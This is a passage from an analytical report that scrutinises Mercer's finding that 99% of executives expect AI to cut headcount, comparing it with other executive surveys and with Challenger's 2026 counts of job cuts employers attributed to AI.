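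The percentages in the two articles support this. When 50 people answer a question and all count equally, each is worth two percentage points, so every result is an even number. All 14 percentages for Indian and South African executives are even, from the 42% of Indian leaders who named talent scarcity to the 88% of South Africans who thought their organisation placed the right amount of trust in its employees. Pollsters often weight their results, counting some people's answers more heavily so that the sample resembles the population. If Mercer had done so here, about half of the 14 numbers would probably be odd, so it apparently didn't weight executives within either country. The method note doesn't mention whether Mercer weighted countries against each other.

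If Mercer didn't weight its responses by country, executives in South Africa count for as much as those in India, whose economy is far larger. That could matter for many of Mercer's results, but hardly for the 99%, because so few executives disagreed. In the worst case, 12 executives disagreed and all of them were in one country, where only 76% of the 50 surveyed would then have expected a reduction. Even if that country made up 40% of the total weight, the global figure would fall only to about 90%.

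National results are much less reliable. For a random sample of 50, the margin of error on a result near 50% is about 14 points. Bizcommunity quotes a Mercer consultant saying that 68% of South African executives expect a high return from redesigning work around AI. The worldwide figure for what is probably the same question is 63%, a difference of two or three people in a sample of 50. Some of the differences between India and the worldwide results are too large to be due to chance. According to Education21, 76% of executives in India plan to flatten hierarchies, compared with 44% worldwide.

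Neither article gives a national figure for the share of executives who expect AI to reduce headcount. Even if Mercer had picked 50 executives in a country at random and all of them had expected a reduction, the true share there could be as low as about 94%.

The size of the companies probably matters more than where they are. Suppose every job has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disappearing because of AI within two years, independently of the others. A company with 100 employees has about a 10% chance of losing at least one job. At a company with 5,000 employees the chance is over 99%, so an executive there would be right to expect "at least some" headcount reduction.

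The web edition doesn't break down the executives' companies by size, though Mercer's *Global Talent Trends 2025 Highlights* (2025) gave such a breakdown for its 1,892 HR leaders. Of these, 23% worked for organisations with fewer than 500 employees and 17% for ones with more than 20,000. Oliver Wyman describes the 415 CEOs in its survey as representing roughly 10% of global market capitalisation, so readers know it reached some very large firms.

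### Impostors, random clicks and agreeable answers

Top executives are rare and busy, and few of them need the vouchers, which makes it tempting for other people to pose as them. If a panel of 100,000 members includes 500 real C-suite executives, and 1% of the others claim such a title to qualify for a better-paid survey, the panel has 995 impostors, about two for every real executive. A careful provider checks titles against professional profiles or company records and removes people who contradict themselves. Mercer's provider may have done these checks, but Mercer doesn't mention them in the method note or say what respondents received for taking part.

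Careless respondents are less of a threat to this figure than usual if the question had few answer options, because near-unanimity limits how many people could have answered at random. Someone answering a yes-or-no question at random will say no half the time. At most about 1.5% of Mercer's executives expected no reduction, so no more than about 3% could have answered that way. If there were six options and only one meant no reduction, the limit rises to about 9%. With a long list of bands, the limit would be higher still and the near-unanimity much less reassuring, because nearly every random answer would count as expecting a reduction.

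Impostors who answer sensibly are harder to detect, and so are respondents who let a chatbot fill in the questionnaire. A chatbot asked to answer as a finance chief will probably give the conventional view, which in the autumn of 2025 was that AI would eliminate jobs. Fake respondents of this kind would leave the 99% unchanged or raise it. The figure would also lose most of its value, because the reason to listen to executives is that they know what their own companies are likely to do.

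Real executives may not know either. 野石 reports that Morohashi, the Mercer Japan consultant who suspects that many of the forecasts have little basis, argues that a company can't usefully discuss headcount until it knows which parts of its work AI would replace and which it would extend. He also thinks people pay too much attention to the jobs that will go, and points out that AI companies are hiring more salespeople. His doubts about the forecasts are more damaging than the problems with panels, because they would apply even to a perfect random sample of real chief executives.

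The 99% could also reflect agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement largely regardless of what it says. Mercer reports several results as the share of people who "agree", including the 63% of executives who think they need to move towards skills-based talent practices. If the 99% also came from asking executives whether they agreed with a statement, some may have said yes out of politeness or haste. A survey designer can check for this by giving half the respondents the opposite statement, such as that AI will not reduce headcount, and comparing the two halves.

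A list of bands is less open to this problem but can still lead people to an answer. Asking "By how much will AI reduce your headcount?" implies that some reduction is normal, and an executive with no firm opinion may pick the lowest band above zero because it seems the most moderate choice. That would barely distort an estimate of the average cut, but Mercer counts every band above zero, so the executive would be included in the 99%.

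### Mercer's commercial interest

Mercer has an interest in how executives read the report. Marsh promotes it as a source of "decision-ready benchmarks" that help companies "justify investment", on a page with a "related solutions" heading. In the introduction, Marsh predicts that organisations that make the most of people and machines "will win big" and that "the rest will be left in the dust".

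Almost any result would have suited this message, so Mercer didn't need 99%. If only 60% of executives had expected a reduction, Mercer could have warned that the other 40% weren't ready for what was coming, and recommended the same redesign. An outside firm collected the answers, so to falsify the figure Mercer would have had to alter them afterwards or find a dishonest supplier, and there is no sign that it did either.

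Mercer's commercial interest is more likely to have influenced what it asked and how it summarised the answers. It chose to count every reduction, however small, and to put the result under a heading about changes that executives are planning. Both choices suit a company that sells reorganisation, and neither requires a false number. Mercer could easily settle most of the doubts by publishing the question and the full spread of answers.

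Readers who distrust consultancies have more reason to question Mercer's explanation of why most companies see no return on AI than its 99% figure. A survey of opinions can't establish that explanation, which Marsh repeats on the page for its work redesign supplement, and Mercer's services depend on it. The 99% is a more modest claim about what some people said they expect.

Mercer also deserves some credit for its method. It has run the survey for years, and it states when and how it collected the answers and how many people were in each group. It surveyed 825 executives, about twice the number of CEOs Oliver Wyman surveyed. It footnotes figures from other research, such as a 2025 Marsh study's finding that 81% of executives admit their leaders struggle to run and transform the business at the same time. The 99% figure has no such footnote, so it presumably comes from the survey itself.

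### No earlier figure to compare

Mercer's survey is in its 11th year and is most useful where it repeats its questions. Mercer compares several of the 2026 results with those from 2024. It reports that the share of executives who think their organisation is well prepared for working with machines fell from 65% to 51%. Over the same two years, the share of employees worried about their skills staying relevant rose from 17% to 47%, according to Mercer's January announcement. The comparisons probably skip 2025 because the Mercer survey behind that year's highlights covered only HR leaders.

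Mercer gives no earlier figure on headcount in the web edition or either press release. Press coverage of the 2024 edition suggests that executives were thinking about AI differently then. *Dead by 2030* (Thier, 2024) led with the deadline they had set for embracing AI at scale. Even if Mercer did ask about headcount that year, readers can't tell whether the 99% is up from, say, 60% or has hardly changed.

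If Mercer reports the result in the same way, the next edition won't show much about whether executives expect deeper cuts. A share of 99% has almost no room to rise, so the headline could stay the same even if executives came to expect cuts five times as deep.

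## How many job cuts executives expect in other surveys

Other surveys have found much smaller shares of executives expecting job cuts than Mercer's 99%. In surveys of large companies, about half of leaders expected or planned AI-related job cuts. In a survey of firms of all sizes, about a quarter did. In both of the surveys in which executives estimated how much AI would change their number of employees, the average estimate was a fall of less than 1%.

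The table compares Mercer's survey with eleven others, listed roughly by when the executives answered. Many of the figures come from press reports. Lichtenberg covered KPMG's survey for Fortune, and Tilo covered the August survey by the property services firm JLL. Deloitte's figures are from The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026), EY's from Human Resources Director's *AI will drive growth at lower headcount, CEOs believe* (2026), and Accenture's from The Star's *Half of UK executives think AI will mean fewer jobs* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reported a study of insurers by the broker Aon and the recruiter Jacobson. S&P Global, which sells financial data, published its own study, De Lima, Johnston and Malin's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026).

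Two of the surveys are academic. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), reports a survey of American finance chiefs conducted for Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), including the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom, covers executives in four countries.

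| Survey | Sample | Date | Question and horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer | 825 C-suite executives, 16 geographies | Sept–Oct 2025 | Will AI lead to at least some headcount reduction? Two years | 99% yes |
| De Lima and colleagues | Firms of all sizes, worldwide | Autumn 2025 | More or fewer staff because of AI? One year | Net balance of -2 points; -13 among large firms |
| Baslandze and colleagues | 734 US finance executives | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | How much will AI change own employment? 2026 | Down by less than 0.4%; down 0.7% at large firms |
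| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | How will AI change own employment? Three years | 26% a fall, 63% no effect; average -0.7% |
| Aon and Jacobson | Insurers with about 10% of the industry's employees | Early 2026 | Planned staff numbers, for any reason? One year | 7% fewer, 43% the same |
| World Economic Forum | Personnel chiefs of large global employers | Jan–March 2026 | Net job creation in own industry, for any reason? One year | 43% weaker, 35% stronger |
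| JLL | Over 2,200 C-suite and property leaders, 21 countries | Jan–April 2026 | Net headcount? Three to five years | 61% growth, 39% reduction |
| Accenture | UK business leaders | Published April 2026 | Net job losses across the economy from AI? Ten years | About half yes |
| Oliver Wyman | 415 CEOs | Published 2026 | Reducing junior roles? | 43%, up from 17% a year earlier |
| EY | 1,200 CEOs, 21 countries | Aug–Sept 2026 | Will AI affect roles and skills more than workforce size? Three years | Four in five yes |
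| Deloitte | 66 UK finance chiefs | Sept–Oct 2026 | Will AI cut headcount? One year | 52% yes |
| KPMG | 400 CEOs of large US companies | Published Oct 2026 | Reductions in some areas because of AI? Two to five years | 53% planning them |

### Cuts in some areas, growth overall

Of the CEOs KPMG surveyed, 53% were planning job cuts in some areas, up from 35% a year earlier, and the share redesigning roles, career paths and teams rose from 65% to 86%. Yet Lichtenberg reports that 89% expected to add staff over the next three years. Of all the CEOs, 60% expected their workforce to grow by less than 5%, 26% expected growth of 6% to 10%, and 2% expected more than that.

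Only 11% of the CEOs didn't expect to grow. Even if every one of them was planning reductions, at least 42% of the whole group planned reductions in some areas and still expected a bigger company. A bank that closes a call centre and hires more engineers than it dismisses would fit this description. Its CEO could truthfully tell Mercer that AI will lead to some headcount reduction. (KPMG asked about two to five years for the reductions and three for total headcount, but the difference probably can't account for so large an overlap.)

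JLL's survey, which seemed to contradict Mercer's, also asked about total headcount. In it, 61% expected growth and 39% expected a reduction. These add up to 100%, so JLL apparently offered no option for an unchanged workforce or left those answers out. Tilo reports that most leaders credited AI with driving growth, but the 61% figure covers expected headcount growth from any cause. Some respondents managed their companies' property and may know less than a finance chief about hiring plans. JLL also has a commercial interest in the result, because growing companies need more offices.

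Insurance is a good industry to check for AI cuts because so much of its work is reading and filling in documents. In Aon and Jacobson's study, only 7% of insurers planned to reduce headcount over the next year, while 43% planned to keep it steady, the largest such share in 15 years. Jeff Rieder of Aon suggested that some of them were pausing hiring to see what AI would do. Insurers planning cuts most often cited automation. However, insurers' plans for the previous year were too optimistic. According to Insurance Journal, property and casualty insurers expected to grow headcount by 1.42% in the year to January 2026 but grew it by 0.81%.

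### Several results near one half

Deloitte, Accenture, EY and Oliver Wyman all have a figure between 43% and 52%, but each describes something different.

Deloitte's question is the closest to Mercer's, but it covered one year instead of two. The 52% represents only 34 of 66 finance chiefs, and the margin of error would be about 12 points even if Deloitte had chosen all 66 at random. The Straits Times headline described the 34 as "more than half of British firms". At least 37 of the 66 worked for companies in the FTSE 100 or FTSE 250, which contain the largest companies on the London stock exchange, so the sample doesn't represent British firms in general. Two thirds of the finance chiefs said they had achieved only a quarter of the changes they ultimately expect from AI, so a question about two years might have produced a higher figure than 52%.

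The executives Accenture surveyed were thinking of the whole British economy over the next decade. An executive who expects AI to destroy jobs elsewhere may still plan to hire, so we can't tell from The Star's "half of UK executives" what those executives' own companies will do.

In EY's survey, 46% of the CEOs of large Canadian companies thought that *many companies* would reach their long-term growth targets with a smaller workforce. An article in Human Resources Director first described this as a view about "their organizations", and gave the wording about many companies only in the next paragraph. In a separate EY poll of 50 Canadian executives in the spring, 20% ranked reduced hiring in certain roles among their top two expected effects on the workforce, while 46% ranked retraining among theirs.

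EY found that four in five CEOs worldwide expect AI to affect roles and skills more than workforce size. That is compatible with large cuts, because a CEO who expects AI to change 60% of the company's jobs and eliminate 15% would agree with the statement.

Oliver Wyman's 43% covers only junior roles, and a company that hires fewer graduates may hire more experienced people instead. The World Economic Forum's figure is also 43%, but it is the share of personnel chiefs who expected weaker job creation in their industry. The question didn't mention AI, and job creation can weaken while the number of jobs grows.

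### S&P Global's study

S&P Global compiles the Purchasing Managers' Index, a measure of business activity based on regular surveys of companies. In the autumn of 2025 it added questions about AI, including whether AI had left each firm with more staff or fewer. De Lima and colleagues report the share of firms with more staff minus the share with fewer. This net balance was -5 percentage points for the past year and -2 for the year ahead. A year earlier, the firms had reported a balance of zero.

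A balance of -5 could mean that 6% of firms shrank because of AI and 1% grew, or that 40% shrank and 35% grew. It doesn't measure how many jobs any of them lost, but it does include growth, which Mercer's figure leaves out.

Large firms reported a balance of -8 for the past year and expected -13 for the next, while medium-sized firms expected +2 and small firms +3. De Lima and colleagues explain that small firms often use AI to take on more work with the same team, and then hire as they grow. Large organisations are more likely to have a formal AI strategy, which may help them see where they could do without people. If Mercer's executives mostly work for large companies, they are probably more likely than the average employer to expect job cuts.

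The balance for the past year also varied by country. It was +9 in Italy, -2 in Germany and -6 in the United Kingdom, while Brazil had a positive balance, China a negative one and India a neutral one. Mercer, by contrast, found at most a dozen executives across 16 geographies who did not expect AI to reduce headcount. The two results are hard to reconcile if both describe a net change in staff, but easier to reconcile if Mercer's executives were counting any job that AI removes.

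S&P Global's panel also includes many firms with little involvement in AI. Only 28% of the panel's firms planned to invest in AI over the following year, and the many non-investors probably help keep the panel's balances close to zero. *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), a summary for the Richmond Fed by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, reports that more than 80% of companies in Baslandze and colleagues' survey expected to spend something on AI in 2026.

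The study also draws on a separate survey of organisations that have invested in AI, run by 451 Research, S&P Global's technology research business. Of these organisations, 64% said they wanted AI to improve process efficiency, 59% employee productivity, and 24% said they wanted it to reduce headcount. Baslandze and colleagues asked the American finance chiefs to rate their motives for investing in AI and got similar answers, with lower labour costs near the bottom.

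These answers are only mildly reassuring, since efficiency often means doing the same work in fewer hours. De Lima and colleagues acknowledge that a company that wants only efficiency may later need fewer people. Executives may also prefer to tell a pollster that they want productivity rather than job cuts.

Besides its survey results, the study reports headcounts for companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large listed companies around the world. In January 2026, 994 of them (83%) had fewer staff than a year earlier, 153 had more, and the remaining 52 had either no change or no data. De Lima and colleagues conclude that AI can't be the only cause of the reductions, because far more companies shrank than the survey's AI-related cuts could explain.

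This may help explain Mercer's result, since executives whose companies were already shrinking could easily have given AI some of the credit.

The 83% calls for some caution, though, because it counts a company that lost one employee the same as one that lost a tenth of its staff. Selling a division also reduces a company's headcount, even if everyone there keeps their job under the new owner. Most companies publish their staff numbers once a year, so some of the figures for January 2026 were probably months old.

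### Surveys that ask for the size of the change

Baslandze and colleagues drew most of their 734 respondents from The CFO Survey, a quarterly panel of finance chiefs. They asked how much AI had changed each company's total employment in 2025 and how much it would do so in 2026. The seven possible answers ranged from an increase of more than 10% to a decrease of more than 10%, with "little to no change" in the middle. To calculate averages, the researchers gave each answer a single value. For example, they counted a fall of 1% to 5% as 3% and a fall of more than 10% as 15%.

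Companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller ones expected it to increase theirs by 0.08%. The Richmond Fed summary, published two months earlier, gave 0.8% for the large companies. After weighting the answers to match the American economy's mix of industries and company sizes, the researchers calculated an expected loss of 501,836 jobs, less than 0.4% of the workforce, with a 95% confidence interval from about 262,000 to 741,000. About three quarters of the expected loss was in finance and high-skill services.

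The same executives expected employment to grow overall. The median company in The CFO Survey's late 2025 wave planned to increase employment by 1.7% in 2026, the radio station WSAU reported. At a typical company, then, AI would slow headcount growth rather than reduce headcount.

The survey also asked, in an open question, which roles and responsibilities AI would replace. Half of the companies said none, 6% weren't sure and 44% named something. Angelo's Fortune article, *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (2026), reported this as 44% of finance chiefs planning AI-related job cuts. That overstates the result, because a finance chief who wrote "data entry" may have meant a task that takes an accountant an hour a day. The answers do have some connection with headcount, since the companies that named something expected AI to reduce their employment slightly, on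 average.

The "9x" in Angelo's headline is a bigger mistake. He divided the expected loss of about 502,000 jobs by the 55,000 layoffs that American employers attributed to AI in 2025. The first number is a net change in employment, so it includes vacancies companies leave unfilled and subtracts jobs AI creates at other companies. The second counts only layoffs for which employers cited AI. John Graham, who co-wrote the study, told Angelo that the results were "not the doomsday job scenario".

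Yotzov and colleagues combined four existing surveys, three of them run by central banks. In the United States and Britain, staff recruit executives by telephone, confirm their identity and employer, and then move them to an online panel. The executives are not paid to take part. The researchers cite earlier work that found up to 80% of respondents were impostors in paid online surveys of rare groups such as executives, which is a serious concern for a survey like Mercer's.

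Executives answer the question about their own company. They first report how AI has affected staff numbers over the past three years, and are then asked "how do you expect this to affect your number of employees" over the next three, in the wording that Yotzov and colleagues showed at a Bank of England conference in June 2026. They can choose a large or small increase, no impact, or a small or large decrease, with 5% separating small from large.

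Sixty-three percent of the executives expected AI to have no impact on employment, 18% expected a small decrease and 8% a large one, which leaves about 11% expecting an increase. On average, they expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. British firms expected a fall of 1.4% and American firms 1.2%. In Australia, 16% of firms expected a decrease and 16% an increase. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

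In the British, American and German surveys, the researchers weighted the answers by employment, so a company with 10,000 employees counted for far more than one with 50. The 63% therefore isn't the result of small firms that have no use for AI. In the survey, 69% of firms were already using AI in some form, though more than 90% said it had not affected their staff numbers over the past three years.

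The executives' past predictions of total sales and employment have generally matched what happened a year later. But the effect of AI alone is harder to predict, or even to identify afterwards, because nobody can observe how many people a company would have employed without AI.

Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British firms that expected a decrease how they would achieve it. The firms expected about two thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more people leaving. If the executives Mercer surveyed had similar methods in mind, most of the reductions they forecast would not be layoffs.

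### From firms to jobs

A survey that counts firms or executives can be turned into an estimate of jobs only with the size of the cuts. If all firms are the same size and none of them grows, then

share of jobs lost = share of firms that cut × average cut at those firms

If 99% of firms each cut 1% of their jobs, the economy loses 0.99 × 1%, or about 1% of its jobs. If only half of firms make cuts, but each cuts 10%, the economy loses 0.5 × 10%, or 5%. The second case eliminates about five times as many jobs, even though about half as many firms make cuts.

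To estimate the net job loss that firms expect, Yotzov and colleagues count a small decrease as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. The 18% of firms that expected a small decrease therefore contribute 0.18 × 2.5%, or 0.45% of jobs, and the 8% that expected a large one contribute 0.08 × 7.5%, or 0.60%, for a total of 1.05%. Firms that expected AI to add staff offset about 0.3 points of this, which gives a net loss close to the published 0.7%.

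More than half of the gross loss comes from 8% of the firms. To produce the same 0.7% loss, Mercer's companies would have to cut an average of seven jobs in every thousand. A company could easily do that by not replacing some of the people who leave.

An estimate that treats all firms equally will probably be too low, because large companies expect deeper AI cuts than small ones in S&P Global's study and in both academic surveys. For example, one firm might have 9,100 employees and nine others 100 each. If only the large firm cuts 5% of its staff, 10% of firms are cutting and 455 jobs are lost, whereas if only the small firms cut 5%, 90% of firms are cutting and 45 jobs are lost.

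Even a perfect calculation would leave out jobs at companies that don't exist yet, and jobs created if AI makes products cheaper and people spend what they save. Yotzov and colleagues warn that their figure excludes both.

### Why Mercer's figure is so much higher

The best comparison for Mercer's 99% is the 26% of firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey that expected AI to reduce their employment. Timing can't explain much of the gap, because the two surveys were only a few months apart. Yotzov and colleagues also asked about a longer period, three years rather than Mercer's two, so their share should if anything be higher.

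The results probably differ partly because Mercer's figure can include executives who expect AI to create more jobs than it removes, while Yotzov and colleagues asked for the net effect. KPMG's survey suggests that many executives expect both cuts and growth.

The surveys also count very small cuts differently. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, the smallest decrease respondents could choose starts at 1%. A finance chief who expects AI to eliminate five jobs in a company of a thousand would choose "little to no change", but would still be counted in Mercer's 99%.

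Company size should also push Mercer's figure up. So would any confusion about whether the question meant headcount at the executives' own firms or across the economy, because executives seem readier to predict job losses elsewhere. About half of the British leaders in Accenture's survey expected AI to cause net job losses across the economy, while only about a quarter of the firms surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected their own headcount to fall. This comparison is only suggestive because the surveys differ in other ways, including their horizons, which were ten years for Accenture and three for Yotzov and colleagues.

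These differences could plausibly raise the figure from a quarter to well over half, but 99% is still surprising. About a year after Mercer's survey, KPMG asked CEOs of large companies about reductions in any area up to five years ahead, and 53% reported planning them. Some of the other 47% may expect cuts that they haven't planned, but Deloitte asked about expectations and got 52%. A sample would have to be very unusual to explain a gap of more than 45 points, so the rest most likely comes from how Mercer asked the question or added up the answers.

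### Expectations since 2025

Most of the surveys that repeat their questions show executives becoming more pessimistic about jobs. Over a year, the share of CEOs planning job cuts rose by 18 points in KPMG's survey, and the share reducing junior roles rose by 26 points in Oliver Wyman's. In Accenture's survey, the share expecting job losses across the economy rose from a third to about half in two years. British firms surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut their employment by 0.8% when asked in early 2025, and by 1.4% when asked around the end of the year. The main exception is S&P Global's survey, in which firms expected the overall balance on jobs to be milder in 2026 than in 2025, though large firms expected the opposite.

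Both academic surveys that estimate the size of the expected job cuts finished in January 2026, before the headlines they might correct, so almost none of their respondents could have known about the AI models released that year. Yotzov and colleagues planned a new wave for May to July 2026, adding Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea, and intend to repeat it every six months. The CFO Survey questioned 530 finance executives in May and June, but Fuqua School of Business' *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026) describes special questions about oil prices, not AI. Baslandze and colleagues had already found that companies expected the share of their staff in routine clerical jobs to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, well after the period the researchers' employment estimate covers. Graham did not extend that estimate, telling Angelo, "Who knows what's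 going to happen in 2028?"

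## Whether AI is causing the job cuts employers announce

In the first eleven months of 2026, American employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced, about a fifth of the total. These figures show that AI has become a common explanation for job cuts, but they are much weaker evidence that it is the cause. They include cuts that will take until 2030 and cuts made to free up money for AI spending. The cuts attributed to AI have also risen far faster than job cuts in the industry where employers cite AI most. But the figures leave out jobs that disappear because a company stops hiring without announcing it.

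### How Challenger assigns a reason

The figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it totals the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason each employer gave. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) warns that these are stated reasons and "not verified causes".

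Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts each job cut under a single reason, so the 26 categories in its *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) add up exactly to the 529,914 cuts announced by then. But layoffs often have several causes. If a company closes an office because sales are falling, and expects software to take over part of the work, Challenger could reasonably file the cuts under "closing", "market conditions" or AI.

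Some of the categories aren't causes. "Restructuring" (73,649 cuts by August) and "cost-cutting" (35,873) describe what a company is doing, whereas "cattle shortage" (2,500 cuts in August, when the meat company Tyson reduced its staff) explains why. Restructuring and cost-cutting together account for nearly as many cuts as the 116,175 attributed to AI by then. AI may be behind some of them, so the AI count could be too low as well as too high.

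The count of stated reasons has no category for overhiring and lists only 686 cuts under international relocation. Companies do overhire and move work abroad, but few want to say so when they announce layoffs, so the count can't show how many cuts these reasons explain.

A job cut in this count is also not necessarily a layoff. According to the exchange operator CME Group, an announced cut can mean eliminating an open position or withdrawing a plan to hire. The cut may happen much later, or never. When an employer announces a reduction that will take several years, Challenger records the announced figure, so one month's total can include jobs that won't be cut for years.

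### The cuts attributed to AI in 2026

| Month | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | about 4,700 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
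| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| Total | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The May figure repeated in the press matches Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for that month and is the highest since the firm began tracking AI. The June and July counts also come from the firm, in *Challenger Report June 2026* (2026) and *Challenger Report*. April's count is from CME Group (2026), and March's is from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2025), a page with later news added. The January, February and September figures are calculated from the published shares and running totals.

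Job cuts attributed to AI rose more than sixteenfold between October and November. AI's abilities can't have improved that much in a month, so the jump must come from a few large employers' announcements. The same was true in 2025, when October alone accounted for 31,309 of the year's 54,836 AI cuts. The total through November is a better guide to the trend than any single month, and it was 160% higher than a year earlier.

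The monthly shares can also be misleading. Employers attributed only about half as many cuts to AI in July as in April, but AI's share was higher in July because they announced far fewer cuts overall.

### Compared with ordinary layoffs

Far more Americans lose their jobs each month than these announcements cover. 李 (2026), in *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷*, reports that 197,000 people filed new claims for unemployment benefits in the week to 26 September, or about 840,000 a month at that rate. Employers attributed 3,961 cuts to AI in September, about one for every 210 claims. May's record number of AI cuts would be less than 5% of a month's claims at the September rate. These cuts would be an even smaller share of all job losses, because many people who lose their jobs never claim benefits.

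That comparison can understate AI's share of layoffs because Challenger's figures miss most of them. All the cuts announced in September came to only about 5% of a month's claims, and small employers rarely announce theirs. If AI caused the same share of unannounced layoffs as employers attributed to it among announced ones, it would have caused 9% of all layoffs in September, not half a percent. The real share is probably well below 9%, because the small firms in S&P Global's survey expected AI to add to their staff.

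The number of new unemployment claims was also close to its lowest since 1969. Horsley and Martin (2026) reported for NPR, in *U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added*, that claims had reached their lowest level in decades by early December. If AI were causing a wave of layoffs across the economy, other layoffs would have to be falling by even more.

Announced cuts have also fallen. The total through November was 41% lower than a year earlier, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Much of that drop is due to the large federal workforce cuts in 2025, but even excluding government, announced cuts were down 15% through August.

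### Procter & Gamble, Allstate, Amazon and UPS

In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Human Resources Director reports that the company named AI among the reasons. Announced cuts in Ohio, where P&G is based, rose to 15,790 in November, from 1,380 a year earlier. P&G's plan probably accounts for most of these. If Challenger attributed the plan to AI, P&G could account for well over half of the job cuts it attributed to AI that month.

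P&G may need few layoffs to reach its target. If 6% of the staff leave each year and P&G replaces none of them, the workforce will be 22% smaller after four years. Much of the reduction will come too late to count towards Mercer's two-year forecast, which ends in autumn 2027.

P&G was also cutting jobs before it announced this plan. Consumer products companies announced 10,057 cuts in August, the most of any industry, which Challenger attributed to announcements at P&G and Estée Lauder. Employers across all industries attributed 3,462 cuts to AI that month, so at least 65% of the consumer products cuts had some other stated reason. P&G was already looking for savings, though AI may well help it run its factories and warehouses with fewer people.

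The insurer Allstate also cited AI as a factor in its November job cuts. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) describes the company as pursuing AI-based efficiency projects. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, their highest monthly total on record. The previous record was 5,459 in November 2008, during a financial crisis. There was no such crisis in November 2026, and insurance involves a lot of paperwork that AI can read and draft, so AI is a more believable explanation here than in many other cases. It would be more convincing still if Allstate said which tasks the software had taken over.

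One or two large insurers can cut enough jobs to set a monthly record while most of the industry keeps its staff. The record is therefore consistent with the survey earlier in the year, in which only 7% of insurers planned to reduce headcount.

Employers' stated reasons for January's biggest job cuts had less to do with AI. Trading Economics' *October US Job Cuts Reach 22-Year High* reports that the delivery company UPS announced 30,000 cuts after parting ways with Amazon. That is more than the total attributed to AI in any month except May. UPS's explanation is unusually easy for outsiders to check because the lost customer was publicly known.

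Amazon announced 16,000 cuts in January. Employers attributed only about 7,600 cuts to AI that month, so Challenger must have filed at least half of Amazon's under another reason. Amazon sells AI services, so it would have a motive to advertise what AI can do. Companies therefore don't blame AI for every layoff they plausibly could.

### Cutting staff to pay for AI

Technology companies have announced 178,450 job cuts in 2026, more than any other industry. Block, Snap and Atlassian are among the companies that cited AI when announcing large layoffs, according to 中财网. HR Dive (2026) quotes a report in which Andy Challenger, the chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said that technology companies are "automating roles, and reallocating budgets toward new capabilities". AI can therefore lead to job cuts either because it does the work or because companies move money from staff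 to AI.

For example, a software company might lay off 100 engineers who each cost $200,000 a year and use the $20 million in annual savings to buy computing power. Andy Challenger described this kind of cut when his firm published its April figures. He said that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is".

A company that lays off engineers to free up money for AI still needs someone to do their work, so it may start hiring again when it spends less on AI or earns more from it. It has little reason to hire them back if AI now does the work. Challenger's figures put both kinds of cut in one category.

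### Is it AI washing?

If companies were only relabelling ordinary layoffs, the number of cuts attributed to AI would rise without much change in the total. Something like this has happened in technology, the main industry citing AI for most of 2026. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts through November, about 25,000 more than the 153,536 they announced in the same period a year earlier. Across all industries, the cuts employers attributed to AI rose by about 88,000 over the same period.

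Technology companies gave reasons other than AI for most of the job cuts they announced in 2025. Employers attributed 54,694 cuts to AI through November 2025. Even if all of those were at technology companies, the companies would still have given other reasons for almost 99,000 cuts. A year later, they were cutting jobs at a similar pace but citing AI much more often.

This suggests that companies are being dishonest, but doesn't prove it. Older causes of technology layoffs, such as overhiring during the pandemic, may have faded just as AI began to replace people. Companies may also have cut jobs because of AI in 2025 without saying so, and become more open about it since.

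Better evidence would come from what companies do after the layoffs. If an employer that blamed AI soon advertises the same jobs again, or fills them in a cheaper country, AI probably wasn't doing the work. The union accuses Qantas of roughly this. Whether the remaining staff produce as much as before would also be useful evidence. Official layoff notices that include a question about automation, as New York's do, are a useful check on what companies tell investors, but employers still fill them in themselves.

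Firms have little incentive to impress investors in a confidential survey, and more than 90% of those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had not affected their staff numbers so far. But that survey ended in January 2026, before most of the AI cuts in the table. The result also doesn't rule out AI layoffs at some large companies, since a handful of employers can account for most of the cuts announced in a month.

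Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October that despite claims of AI "replacing" workers en masse, "we are not seeing that in the labor data". Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes the count of announced job cuts, said in its *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) that AI was shifting the labour market but "not dismantling it".

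### Comparing jobs that AI can and can't do

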